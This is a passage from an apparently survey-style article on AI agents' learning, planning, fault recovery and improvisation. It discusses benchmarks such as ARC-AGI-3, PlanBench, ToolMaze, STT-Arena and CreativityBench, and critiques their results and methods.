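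OpenAI has the better argument about what the models can learn. Unlike the strategies in the Duke harness, retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games. The people in ARC Prize's tests could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Even its score of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness may be better than an average person's, since OpenAI estimates 48 per cent for people on the easier public games.

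A high score could still come partly from preparation. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to be unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but cannot rule it out.

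Strands Agents reports a higher score, 99.95 per cent, for Claude Opus 5 using the Strands Agents harness. The company was measuring its own product, and the score would need to be confirmed on the private games to be comparable with ARC Prize's figures. ARC Prize had shown at the launch that a harness can score 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Learning them is also expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed.

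### Ordinary video games

Commercial video games are a broader test, because thousands of designers have made them for people, not machines. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that no AI system can learn an arbitrary new game as quickly as a person can. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they propose that a system should be able to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them, after the playing time a person would need. NYU Tandon's summary, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, puts this time at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player.

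Togelius and colleagues find a different obstacle in each of the main methods:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can take millions or billions of attempts. The result is often tied so closely to one game that a change in the colours on the screen can ruin it.
- Planning systems, such as those that play chess, need less training for each game but depend on a fast and accurate simulation. Most modern video games don't provide one.
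- Language models have trained mainly on text, not on sequences of game states and actions. When they succeed at well-known games, they often depend on software built for that particular game, and they lack a way to accumulate and refine knowledge over many hours of play.

Trial and error is slow. Popular Science cites a system that needed about four million key presses, or roughly 37 hours of continuous play, to finish one game, whereas people usually work out even completely new game mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues think language models are so good at programming because it is a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback, and the models have had an enormous amount of practice at it.

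*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, describes a benchmark of arcade-style games for language models. It includes a special language for specifying new games and levels quickly, so that models can't simply learn the existing ones. In an interview summarised in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that every language model failed on a game benchmark he had updated for them.

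Togelius and colleagues predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a game it had not seen before. Their paper was out by early April 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 0.50 per cent. The prediction no longer holds for simple turn-based games. OpenAI also points to GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the period covered by the model's training data. That is weaker evidence, because the game is a sequel and the model may have known a lot about its predecessor.

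Their main claim concerns the 100 most popular games, which are harder. Many run in real time, take place in three dimensions or last for dozens of hours, and some, such as Red Dead Redemption, don't have a single definite goal. An agent that can learn a puzzle on a small grid in a few minutes may still fail at these games, and nobody appears to have carried out the proposed test.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *AI GameStore*. They started with 7,500 entries in the App Store's popularity charts and 500 independent games on Steam, and selected 100 that were popular and suitable for short sessions. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each game, and a person played it and helped correct it. This took about half an hour per game, so they can keep adding new ones. They keep 90 of the 100 games private.

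Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people to play ten games each, for two minutes per game, and tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-32B, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. The models received a description of each game and could keep notes. They were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after each second of play to let them choose their next actions. Many models needed at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

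The best model scored 8.5 per cent of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean across games, which gives great weight to failures. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 for each game and the lowest possible score at 1. A model that matched the human median on half the games and scored 1 on the rest would get √(100 × 1) = 10, although its ordinary average would be about 50. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, scored between 10 and 30 per cent of the human median on most of the others, and beat the median on a handful of easy games.

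Models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game works. They did about as badly on puzzles and other games that need little coordination, so slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause of their low scores. They approached human scores only on games that relied heavily on a single ability.

All seven models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published AI GameStore results for newer ones. Since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much between March and September, the 8.5 per cent is a poor guide to what current models would achieve. A new run would show whether their progress extends to games with real-time action and games that people made for fun rather than to test AI.

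### Where a lesson is kept

Continual learning depends partly on where a system stores what it learns. A system based on a language model can store this in its context, in an external memory or in its weights.

The context is the text that the model receives with each request, including the earlier conversation. The model can use a lesson in the context immediately, without training, but space is limited. One ARC-AGI-3 picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models use about one token per cell. A context of 175,000 tokens therefore holds at most 42 pictures, and fewer once the model's reasoning is included. When the context is full, the harness has to delete or summarise something, and a summary may omit a detail that matters later. OpenAI adds that models can do slightly worse when the context is nearly full. A lesson that exists only in the context is also lost when the conversation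 ends.

An external memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database, that the agent can consult. It can be very large and last indefinitely. The Duke harness let a model write short programs to search its record of past moves, so it didn't have to keep the whole record in its context. A memory can also hold working programs. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting, and predicting the guards' patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what it observed.

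External memory helps only if the agent records the right things and can find them again. A robot that files its note about the badge under "nurses" may not look there the next time it waits at the lift. A mistaken note can also mislead the agent long afterwards, unless the agent checks its notes against new evidence, as WorldEvolver does with its rules.

A lesson stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up no space in the context and doesn't have to be looked up. One way to store it there is test-time training, which briefly trains the model on the examples in a new puzzle before it answers. The method scored 53.5 per cent on the private version of the first ARC benchmark in 2024. In 2025, the winners of the competition on the second ARC benchmark combined it with artificial training puzzles and scored 24 per cent with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

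The main danger of changing the weights is that new lessons overwrite old ones. Suppose a simple model predicts the wait at a lift as w minutes for each person in the queue. At the main lift, the correct value of w is 1. The robot then spends a month in the east wing, where each person adds 3 minutes to the wait. Training on the new data alone moves w to 3, so the model now predicts a wait of 12 minutes for a queue of four at the main lift, instead of the correct 4. Training on an equal mixture of old and new data moves w to about 2, which is wrong for both lifts. The model needs a separate weight for each lift and enough examples of both to set them. A large model has billions of weights and so more room to keep lessons apart, but a change made for one purpose can still affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

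OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol measured the ability to keep lessons in the context during a single game, which is narrower than continual learning. A full test of continual learning would teach a system a series of tasks and then test it on both the old and the new ones. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on one another, so a player who forgets the early rules will struggle later. Retention made a large difference, raising the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, although OpenAI changed both memory settings and did not report a separate score for each. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the experiment did not test whether lessons from one game helped in the next.

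## Planning ahead and replanning when a plan breaks

After the hospital robot learns that the east lift needs a badge, it still has to work out how to get the medicine to the ward. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal.

### The planning problem

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines a classical planning problem as a domain, a starting state and a goal. In this simplest type of planning problem, every action has one certain result. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions the agent can take. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

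The robot's action "ride the main lift to the fourth floor" might look like this:

- Preconditions: the robot is at the main lift on the ground floor, and the main lift works.
- Makes true: the robot is on the fourth floor.
- Makes false: the robot is on the ground floor.

In symbols, an action a is possible in state s if s contains all of its preconditions, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

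where del(a) is the set of facts it makes false and add(a) the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. A planner is a program that searches for a valid plan.

To replan after the breakdown, the robot removes "the main lift works" from its current state and searches for a new plan from there. If a rule has changed as well, for example if the east lift now requires a badge, the robot must also correct the domain, or the new plan will fail too.

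### Preparing for trouble or waiting for it

An agent can prepare a plan with branches, which researchers call a contingent plan. The robot might set out with the instruction "take the main lift; if it is out of order, go to the east lift and ask a nurse to badge you in". It can then respond at once to a breakdown, but only one that somebody thought of. The number of branches also grows quickly, since ten conditions that may each hold or fail give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

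An agent that replans only after its plan fails does no extra planning while the plan works. But by the time it has to replan, it may have used up the battery charge or the time that a better plan needed.

A third method is to replan constantly over a short horizon, as in the rollout loop described earlier. An agent that does this adjusts to small surprises without treating them as failures. However, a robot that plans only two minutes ahead may take the quickest corridor to a distant ramp and arrive without enough charge to climb it.

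Whether a branch is worth preparing depends on how likely the trouble is. Suppose preparing the east-lift branch takes 2 minutes and cuts the delay after a breakdown from 30 minutes to 10. If p is the probability of a breakdown, the average cost is 2 + 10p minutes with the branch and 30p minutes without it. The branch pays when

2 + 10p < 30p, or p > 0.1.

At a 5 per cent risk, the robot loses 2.5 minutes on average with the branch and 1.5 without it, so it should set off without the branch. At 20 per cent, the branch reduces the average loss from 6 minutes to 4.

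The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the robot can reuse the same branch on ten trips, preparation takes 0.2 minutes a trip and saves time overall when the risk of a breakdown is above 1 per cent. If the robot recognises only half of breakdowns in time to use the branch, the average saving per breakdown falls from 20 minutes to 10 and the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Minutes may also be the wrong measure, because a delay of 30 minutes might spoil a medicine that would survive a delay of 10. The calculation also needs the probability of a breakdown, which the robot may not know.

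Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, compared planning everything in advance with planning from feedback in 12 language models that also accept images. In one test, the model wrote a complete plan before acting, including every call to a tool (an outside program such as a booking system). In another, it received the record of a partly finished task, including the tools' outputs, and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged the answers.

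Every model did better with feedback. GPT-5 got 74.5 per cent of whole plans and 77.4 per cent of next steps right, while the older GPT-4o got 19.5 per cent of whole plans and 57.6 per cent of next steps right. This doesn't show that an agent planning step by step would finish more tasks, because each next-step answer covers only a small part of a task, and errors build up over a series of actions as they do in a rollout.

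Sun and colleagues found better evidence for the value of feedback when they added between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's score on whole plans fell from 77.3 to 55.4 per cent, but its score on next steps fell only from 85.3 to 78.7 per cent. Choosing a wrong tool early in a complete plan can make every later step wrong.

### Whether language models can plan

For several years, many planning researchers argued that language models cannot plan. They held that a model that writes a sensible itinerary for a holiday in Rome has combined itineraries it has read, without working out whether each step makes the next one possible. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because researchers cannot tell from everyday tasks like this whether a model is planning or recalling.

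Their main test was Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model received the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and a program checked its plan. In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34.3 per cent. It did no better at predicting the result of a given series of actions, getting 31.8 per cent right.

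PlanBench also tests replanning. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block, and the model has to continue from there. GPT-4 found a valid new plan in 48.1 per cent of cases. The model is told about the change, so the test measures only whether it can replan, not whether it can notice a surprise or work out what happened.

PlanBench includes disguised versions of its problems, which replace the familiar names with misleading words or random strings. "Unstack the red block from the blue block" might become "qx7 k2 m9". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so a conventional planner, which uses only these, performs exactly as before. But a language model may have been trained on many solutions to block-stacking puzzles, and may produce a typical one without checking the stated rules. If its score falls sharply when the names change, it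 was relying on familiar wording. A small drop is harder to interpret, since meaningful names also help people keep track of rules.

In early tests, disguising the problems made language models fail almost completely. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that newer models did much better. They have since added results for models released in 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight domains used in the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas a commonly used PlanBench set stops at 5 blocks and 16 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

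| System | Solved with familiar names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the strongest of the three conventional planners in the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it overall, solving 45 problems to the planner's 30 in one domain and 44 to 23 in another. But in Miconic, a domain about carrying passengers in a lift, the planner solved all 45 problems and Gemini solved 36.

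GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solutions when the names changed, so it still depended on wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 per cent, although it wrote much more private reasoning. One objection is that a model can recognise a disguised problem from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. If recognition had raised its score, one would expect smaller losses in the domains it recognised. It lost seven solutions in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the rest.

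These results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan, at least for problems with a complete and correct description. Conventional planners are still useful, partly because they need much less hardware. They ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, and often finished within seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid or the shortest possible. One compromise is to have the model write a program that solves a whole class of problems. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that such programs compete with conventional planners on easy domains.

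### ToolMaze

In Corrêa and colleagues' problems, nothing goes wrong after the plan begins. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolMaze to test what language-model agents do when a tool breaks in the middle of a task. The agent receives a request, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros, and has to call a series of tools in a workable order. All 270 tools are simulations with fixed replies, so every model encounters the same faults.

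ToolMaze has 100 tasks for each of four structures:

- C1 is a single chain of tool calls with no alternatives.
- C2 has a step for which the agent can substitute another tool or short series of tools.
- C3 has a point where one series of tools can replace another whole series.
- C4 combines several such points in a longer task, with 11 calls on average compared with about 5 in C1.

Zhu and colleagues ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 cases. An explicit fault produces an error message. An implicit fault produces a reply in the correct format but with wrong content. Either can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. The agent's choices determine where the fault occurs, so if two tools can do the same job, the one the agent calls first will fail.

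They measured three things. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent handles correctly. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent actually met the fault, and counts how often it responded properly, whether or not it went on to finish the task. The recovery cost of a run that met the fault is

1 − c\*/c

if the agent succeeds, where c is the number of calls it made from the fault onwards and c\* the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that uses eight calls where six would do has a cost of 0.25. If the agent fails, the cost is 1.

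The table shows average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, after a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Example | Proper response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | "Service temporarily unavailable" | Call the tool again | 81% |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool permanently removed" | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 38% |
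| Implicit, temporary | The first reply gives a city's temperature as −50 °C | Call the tool again | 28% |
| Implicit, permanent | Every reply confirms a booking but gives no booking number | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 18% |

Averaged over temporary and permanent faults, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the fault was implicit. The two temporary faults are the cleanest comparison, because repeating the call fixes both. Recovery fell from 81 per cent when the tool returned an error message to 28 per cent when it returned a wrong reply. Agents that repeat the call after an error message are able to retry, so most of this drop probably comes from accepting the wrong reply. Zhu and colleagues required every wrong reply to be detectable by common sense, without outside information, and a wrong but believable temperature would be harder to catch.

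Failing to notice a problem does not fully explain why models continue with a broken plan. In one published example, a model recognised that the data were corrupt but still called the next tool.

With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55 per cent of implicit temporary faults, compared with 8 per cent without it. So the model could detect many of the errors but did not check for them unprompted. Besides alerting the models to possible errors, the warning told them to consider other combinations of tools and to stop if no approach would work. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in tasks with a fault, so it is unclear how many correct replies a warned agent would reject.

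The drop from 81 to 38 per cent between the two explicit faults has a different cause, since both produce an error message. After a permanent fault, the agent has to find another route or recognise that none exists. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 61 per cent of explicit permanent faults in C2, where a substitute for a single step was available. It recovered from 35 per cent in C3, where it might have to replace a series of steps, and 26 per cent in C1, where the correct response was to stop and report the problem.

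Zhu and colleagues also interpret the high recovery costs of implicit faults as a sign of many wasted calls. This is only partly justified, because every failed run gets a recovery cost of 1, even if the agent gave up after a single call.

Zhu and colleagues' most general claim is that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Among the six models with publicly available weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is weak evidence for a trend because the six models come from only four developers and differ in training as well as size. ToolMaze compares models only with one another, so it does not show how far they fall short of people.

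### Failures to notice, diagnose and find an alternative

Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes 300 cases in which the model sees an error from an important tool, has a substitute available, and must choose its next action. Showing the error largely removes the need to notice the fault. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3 per cent. GPT-4o did so in only 42.3 per cent, and in 46.3 per cent it used some other tool for a different action, which suggests it often failed to find the substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3 per cent of cases.

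Calling the tool again is the right response to a temporary fault in ToolMaze, and an agent can't always tell from one error whether a fault is temporary or permanent. A model that calls the tool again here seems to have mistaken a permanent fault for a temporary one. The best models' scores here are about twice the average recovery rate for explicit permanent faults in ToolMaze, partly because this task is easier, since the model has to choose only one action and there is always a substitute.

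Some models also kept going after a task became impossible. When Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 declined the task in 75 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72 per cent of tasks with openly contradictory requirements. A missing tool is easier to overlook than a contradiction, because the model has to check the whole plan against the list of tools to notice that one is missing.

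In other tests the surroundings change while the tools keep working. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which an event invalidates the agent's plan partway through. For example, prices may change just as an agent is about to buy the cheapest flight. In some tasks the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent has to say so. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.4 per cent of the tasks. Hui and colleagues also gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best of the three still solved fewer than half.

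Hui and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones and found three recurring patterns:

- Acting on an outdated state. After a road closes, the agent keeps requesting the same route instead of checking what has changed.
- Misdiagnosing the change. The agent treats a legal restriction as a technical fault and tries to repair it.
- Not checking the result. The agent moves supplies to where they are needed and stops, although there are still too few.

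They describe using outdated information as a dominant failure, but the comparison does not cleanly separate it from misdiagnosis. An agent that repeats a blocked request may have missed the error message, or may have read it and assumed the fault would pass. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the agent, before it acts, what it thinks has changed. ToolMaze and the broken-tool test by Sun and colleagues also measure diagnosis indirectly, from the agent's actions, so it is the least well measured of the three abilities.

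Models handled expired deadlines and moved resources fairly well. They did much worse when they had to reorder their priorities, avoid a restricted route or deal with a failure that caused others. Fixing one step is often not enough in these cases, because the change affects the steps that depend on it.

None of the three tests includes GPT-6 Astra or other models released since the summer. Training may also reduce some of the weaknesses. Hui and colleagues took successful runs, had a language model remove blind retries and add the missing checks, and trained a small model on 2,212 of the edited runs. After further training by trial and error, the model's score rose from about 11 to 27 per cent, level with the far larger GLM-5.1. However, the same process produced the training and test tasks, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with that kind of task rather than a general ability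 to replan.

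## Finding new uses for what is at hand

In most tests with broken tools, the agent's list of tools included a substitute. But sometimes no combination of the listed tools and actions will reach the goal. Suppose the hospital robot is stuck at a broken lift with medicine that must stay cold. It knows only how to drive, load, unload and call lifts, and no sequence of these actions will keep the medicine cold. An insulated meal trolley stands a metre away, but the robot has to learn that the trolley can serve as a cool box before any planner can include it in a plan.

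### MacGyver problems

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) formally defined this situation in *The MacGyver Test*. They named the test after MacGyver, a secret agent in a 1980s American television series who escaped from danger with paper clips and rubber bands.

Their definition uses the planning notation of states, actions and goals, but with two sets of states and actions. The agent's world contains everything that its sensors and body allow it to perceive and do. Its subdomain contains only the part of that world it currently knows about. A MacGyver problem is a planning problem whose goal the agent can reach in its world but not in its subdomain. If R(W) is the set of states reachable from the start in the world, and R(Σ) the set reachable in the subdomain, then some state in R(W) must contain the goal and no state in R(Σ) may contain it. (The formula in the paper is stricter than this. It requires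 the goal to hold in every state that only the larger world makes reachable, which would exclude almost any realistic case.)

In a MacGyver problem, the agent is able to do what is needed but does not know that it can. Such a problem lies between ordinary replanning, where the robot already knows about a second lift it can use, and a problem with no solution however much the robot learns, such as when it has wheels and the only way up is a staircase.

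Sarathy and Scheutz's main example is a screw that sits loosely in two blocks of wood and needs tightening. The agent has a toolbox with a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer. A coin, a mug, a towel and a roll of duct tape lie nearby. Normally the agent picks up the screwdriver, engages it with the screw and turns it, but now the screwdriver is missing. The agent could proceed like this:

1. It recognises the impasse. Its rules allow it to engage a screw only with a tool designed for screws, and the screwdriver was the only one, so no sequence of known actions reaches the goal.
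2. It loosens a rule. Instead of "engage the screw with a tool", it considers "engage the screw with an object", which makes the coin, the mug, the towel and the tape into candidates.
3. It compares the candidates' physical properties with what the job requires. The slot in the screw needs something thin and rigid, which suits the coin but not the mug or the towel.
4. It tests the coin by putting it in the slot, turning it, and checking whether the screw moves.
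5. If the test fails, it uses the result to extend its knowledge again. A screw at the bottom of a deep hole is out of the coin's reach, so the agent might grip the coin with the pliers and secure it with tape.
6. It remembers what worked, so that the next missing screwdriver is an ordinary planning problem.

The third step saves the most work. Without the screwdriver, the agent has six objects, which it can use singly, in 15 pairs or in 20 sets of three. A room with 30 objects has 4,060 sets of three, and each set can fit together in many ways, so testing them all would take longer than buying a new screwdriver.

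Whether a problem counts as a MacGyver problem also depends on how the agent's knowledge is written down. In Sarathy and Scheutz's rules, the agent may pick up only a tool designed for a fastener, which apparently excludes the pliers. If it could pick them up, the remaining rules would let it grab the screw with them and tighten it, and the same task would be an ordinary planning problem.

### The difficulty of recognising one

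Sarathy and Scheutz proved that a program can always determine whether something is a MacGyver problem, because the world and the subdomain are finite and the program can search them completely. They also proved that this task is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

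Short descriptions can produce enormous searches because one relation can apply to many combinations of objects. A relation between three things, such as "x connects y to z", gives 10³ = 1,000 possible facts in a room with ten objects. Each fact can be true or false, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A relation between six things gives a million possible facts, although its description is hardly any longer.

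To prove hardness, Sarathy and Scheutz convert an ordinary planning problem into a question about MacGyver problems. They treat the planning problem as the agent's subdomain and build a larger world by adding a new goal state and actions that lead to it from every other state. According to the printed proof, the original problem is solvable if and only if the new one is a MacGyver problem.

This equivalence seems to be reversed. The goal is always reachable in the larger world, so the new problem is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original problem is unsolvable.

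The result still holds after the correction because EXPSPACE is closed under complement. If a program can answer a yes-or-no question within the memory limit, swapping its answers solves the opposite question within the same limit. Recognising unsolvable planning problems is therefore as hard as recognising solvable ones, and the construction shows that MacGyver problems are at least as hard.

This worst-case bound applies to the hardest problems that the notation can express, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of typical ones. Ordinary planning has the same bound in the same notation, yet conventional planners often solve large competition problems within seconds. In the screwdriver example, a program needs to check only three tools to find that none will work.

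The theorem also assumes that the program has a complete description of the agent's world. The agent lacks one by definition, so it couldn't settle the question even with unlimited memory. It can establish that its present knowledge contains no plan, but not whether looking further will produce one. Because it may search for a substitute that doesn't exist, it also needs a rule for when to give up.

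Sarathy and Scheutz proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that lists the best ways of extending the agent's knowledge to solve it. No algorithm can calculate this length for every problem, so a tester would have to approximate it. Their paper describes a framework for tests and does not report how any agent performed.

### Substituting, building and discovering

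*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) surveyed existing methods and broadened the definition of creative problem solving to cover systems that learn as well as systems that plan. In its example, a robot must leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses the switch. The robot knows how to push a box onto an empty square, but it has to discover that it can also push the box onto the switch.

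The simplest method is to substitute one object for another. Levihn and Christensen, in work that Gizzi and colleagues describe, gave a robot a mapping from each failed action to the properties an object would need to make that action possible. If the robot can't cross a gap, it looks for something that could serve as a bridge and adds that object to its plan. Other researchers had robots use a bowl in place of a basket. A substitute may also require a different movement. A robot that has learned to use a short-handled ladle will miss the pot if it repeats the motion with a much longer one, so one group developed ways to adapt the motion.

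When no single object will do, the agent can build a tool. A system called Robogyver combined available objects into new tools, and another designed tools and 3D-printed them. Several robots built ramps to get over uneven ground. Building offers many more possibilities than substitution, but the agent must also predict whether the parts will stay joined. For example, a coin taped to pliers may have the right shape but come loose at the first turn.

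The third method changes or discovers an action instead of an object. Sarathy and Scheutz give the example of an agent that has to move a block without touching it, but whose known actions all involve gripping the block. The agent can reach the goal by putting a towel over the block and pushing the towel, but it must first add "covered" to the facts it can represent and "push" to its actions. Some of the robots in Gizzi and colleagues' survey discovered actions by babbling, or trying out variations of their movements and recording the effects. Trying actions in a physics simulator first is safer and uses fewer resources, provided the simulator is accurate for the objects involved.

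The hospital robot could use any of the three methods. It could put the medicine in the meal trolley, pack it in a bag with frozen gel packs from the ward kitchen, or learn that saying "please hold your badge to the reader" to a nurse opens the lift. The last involves no new object, so a designer who thought of improvisation only as tool use might overlook it.

This research provides weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests. Gizzi and colleagues point out that many methods choose a substitute but never use it. A program might choose a rock to replace a hammer, and the researchers would compare that choice with a label recording how suitable rocks are for hammering. They can't tell from the label whether this particular rock would crumble or whether the robot could grip it. The robot experiments in the survey also date from about 2021 or earlier, so they don't show what robots controlled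 by today's much larger models can do.

Gizzi and colleagues considered improvisation like that on Apollo 13 to be beyond the AI of their time. In 1970, the crew of the damaged spacecraft had to adapt carbon dioxide filters from one module to fit another, using a sock, a plastic bag, the cover of a flight manual and a lot of duct tape. This is a demanding standard for machines. The astronauts had help from ground control, and an account quoted by Sarathy and Scheutz mentions two days of continuous work on the problem.

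### From the MacGyver dataset to CreativityBench

Language models let researchers study new uses for objects without a robot, by describing the objects in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues released the MacGyver dataset, a collection of everyday problems that require using objects in unconventional ways. In one problem, the solver must get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken foam noodle, leaking goggles and a pair of long tongs. Solving these problems requires overcoming functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role.

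Answers to such questions are hard to mark, because a model describes its solution in its own words and a judge has to decide whether it would work. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a more methodical prompt would help GPT-4.1-mini answer 100 problems from this dataset, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. With this prompt, the model had to list the tools, divide them into parts, work out each part's properties and then derive possible uses. The average feasibility score rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, and the answers became slightly less creative.

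They then built a benchmark, published in May 2026, in which each question has one expected answer. First, GPT-5.2 described 3,816 household objects and their 26,238 parts, and listed about 157,000 possible uses along with the properties that make each use possible. For each of about 14,000 tasks, it then picked a use, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key, and wrote a situation in which that use would be the best solution. Finally, it added 3 to 12 other objects to each task, after checking that none offered a better solution.

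The model taking the test is given the situation and a description of every part of every object. It must choose an object and a part, and explain how to use them. The table shows how often the ten models made the expected choice, along with the results of a smaller study with people.

| Test-taker | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% |
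| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of the models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People (100 tasks) | 45.0% | 14.6% |

On average, the models' score fell by 63 per cent when they had to name the right part as well as the right object. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often identify which object might help but not which physical feature makes it useful. In a sample of failures, the most common error was choosing an object that could not physically do the job. Models also often credited an object with a feature it did not have.

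Some of the fall is unavoidable, since any second requirement lowers a score. The objects have about seven parts on average, so guessing the part after finding the right object would succeed roughly 14 per cent of the time. The models picked the right part 37 per cent of the time.

Larger models did only a little better. In the Qwen3 family, increasing the parameters from 4 billion to 14 billion added 6.0 percentage points to the stricter score, and a further increase to 32 billion added 1.1. The gain per doubling of parameters fell from about 3.3 points to about 0.9. Instructions to reason step by step also made little difference, changing the score by between −1.2 and +3.9 points across eight models.

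Scores fell much more when a model saw only the names of the objects and had to ask for each description. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 per cent on the sample used for this comparison, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9 to 7.0 per cent. Five of the eight models answered after two or three turns on average. When GPT-5.2 got both the object and the part wrong, it had examined the right object in only 8 per cent of cases. An agent that settles on the first plausible object will often miss a better one. The models in AutumnBench similarly made little use of resets or waiting to gather evidence.

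People did worse than most of the models on CreativityBench, however, so the results do not establish a capability gap. Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the tasks and chose the expected object and part in 14.6 per cent of cases. Given the right object, they picked the right part 32 per cent of the time, about as often as the models. Qian and colleagues attribute the low human score to the burden of tracking so many objects and properties in text. This is plausible, since people normally see and handle a key instead of reading a list of its parts. But it also means that these results do not show how models compare with people at improvising.

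The expected answers are also debatable. GPT-5.2 decided which use was best, and people who later reviewed those decisions rated them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. Some answers counted as wrong may be good solutions. The judge, a smaller Gemini model, rated GPT-5.2's proposals 4.39 out of 5 for feasibility when GPT-5.2 chose the expected part, and 4.30 when it chose the wrong object altogether. In direct comparisons the judge strongly preferred the expected answers, but it had also received the arguments for them.

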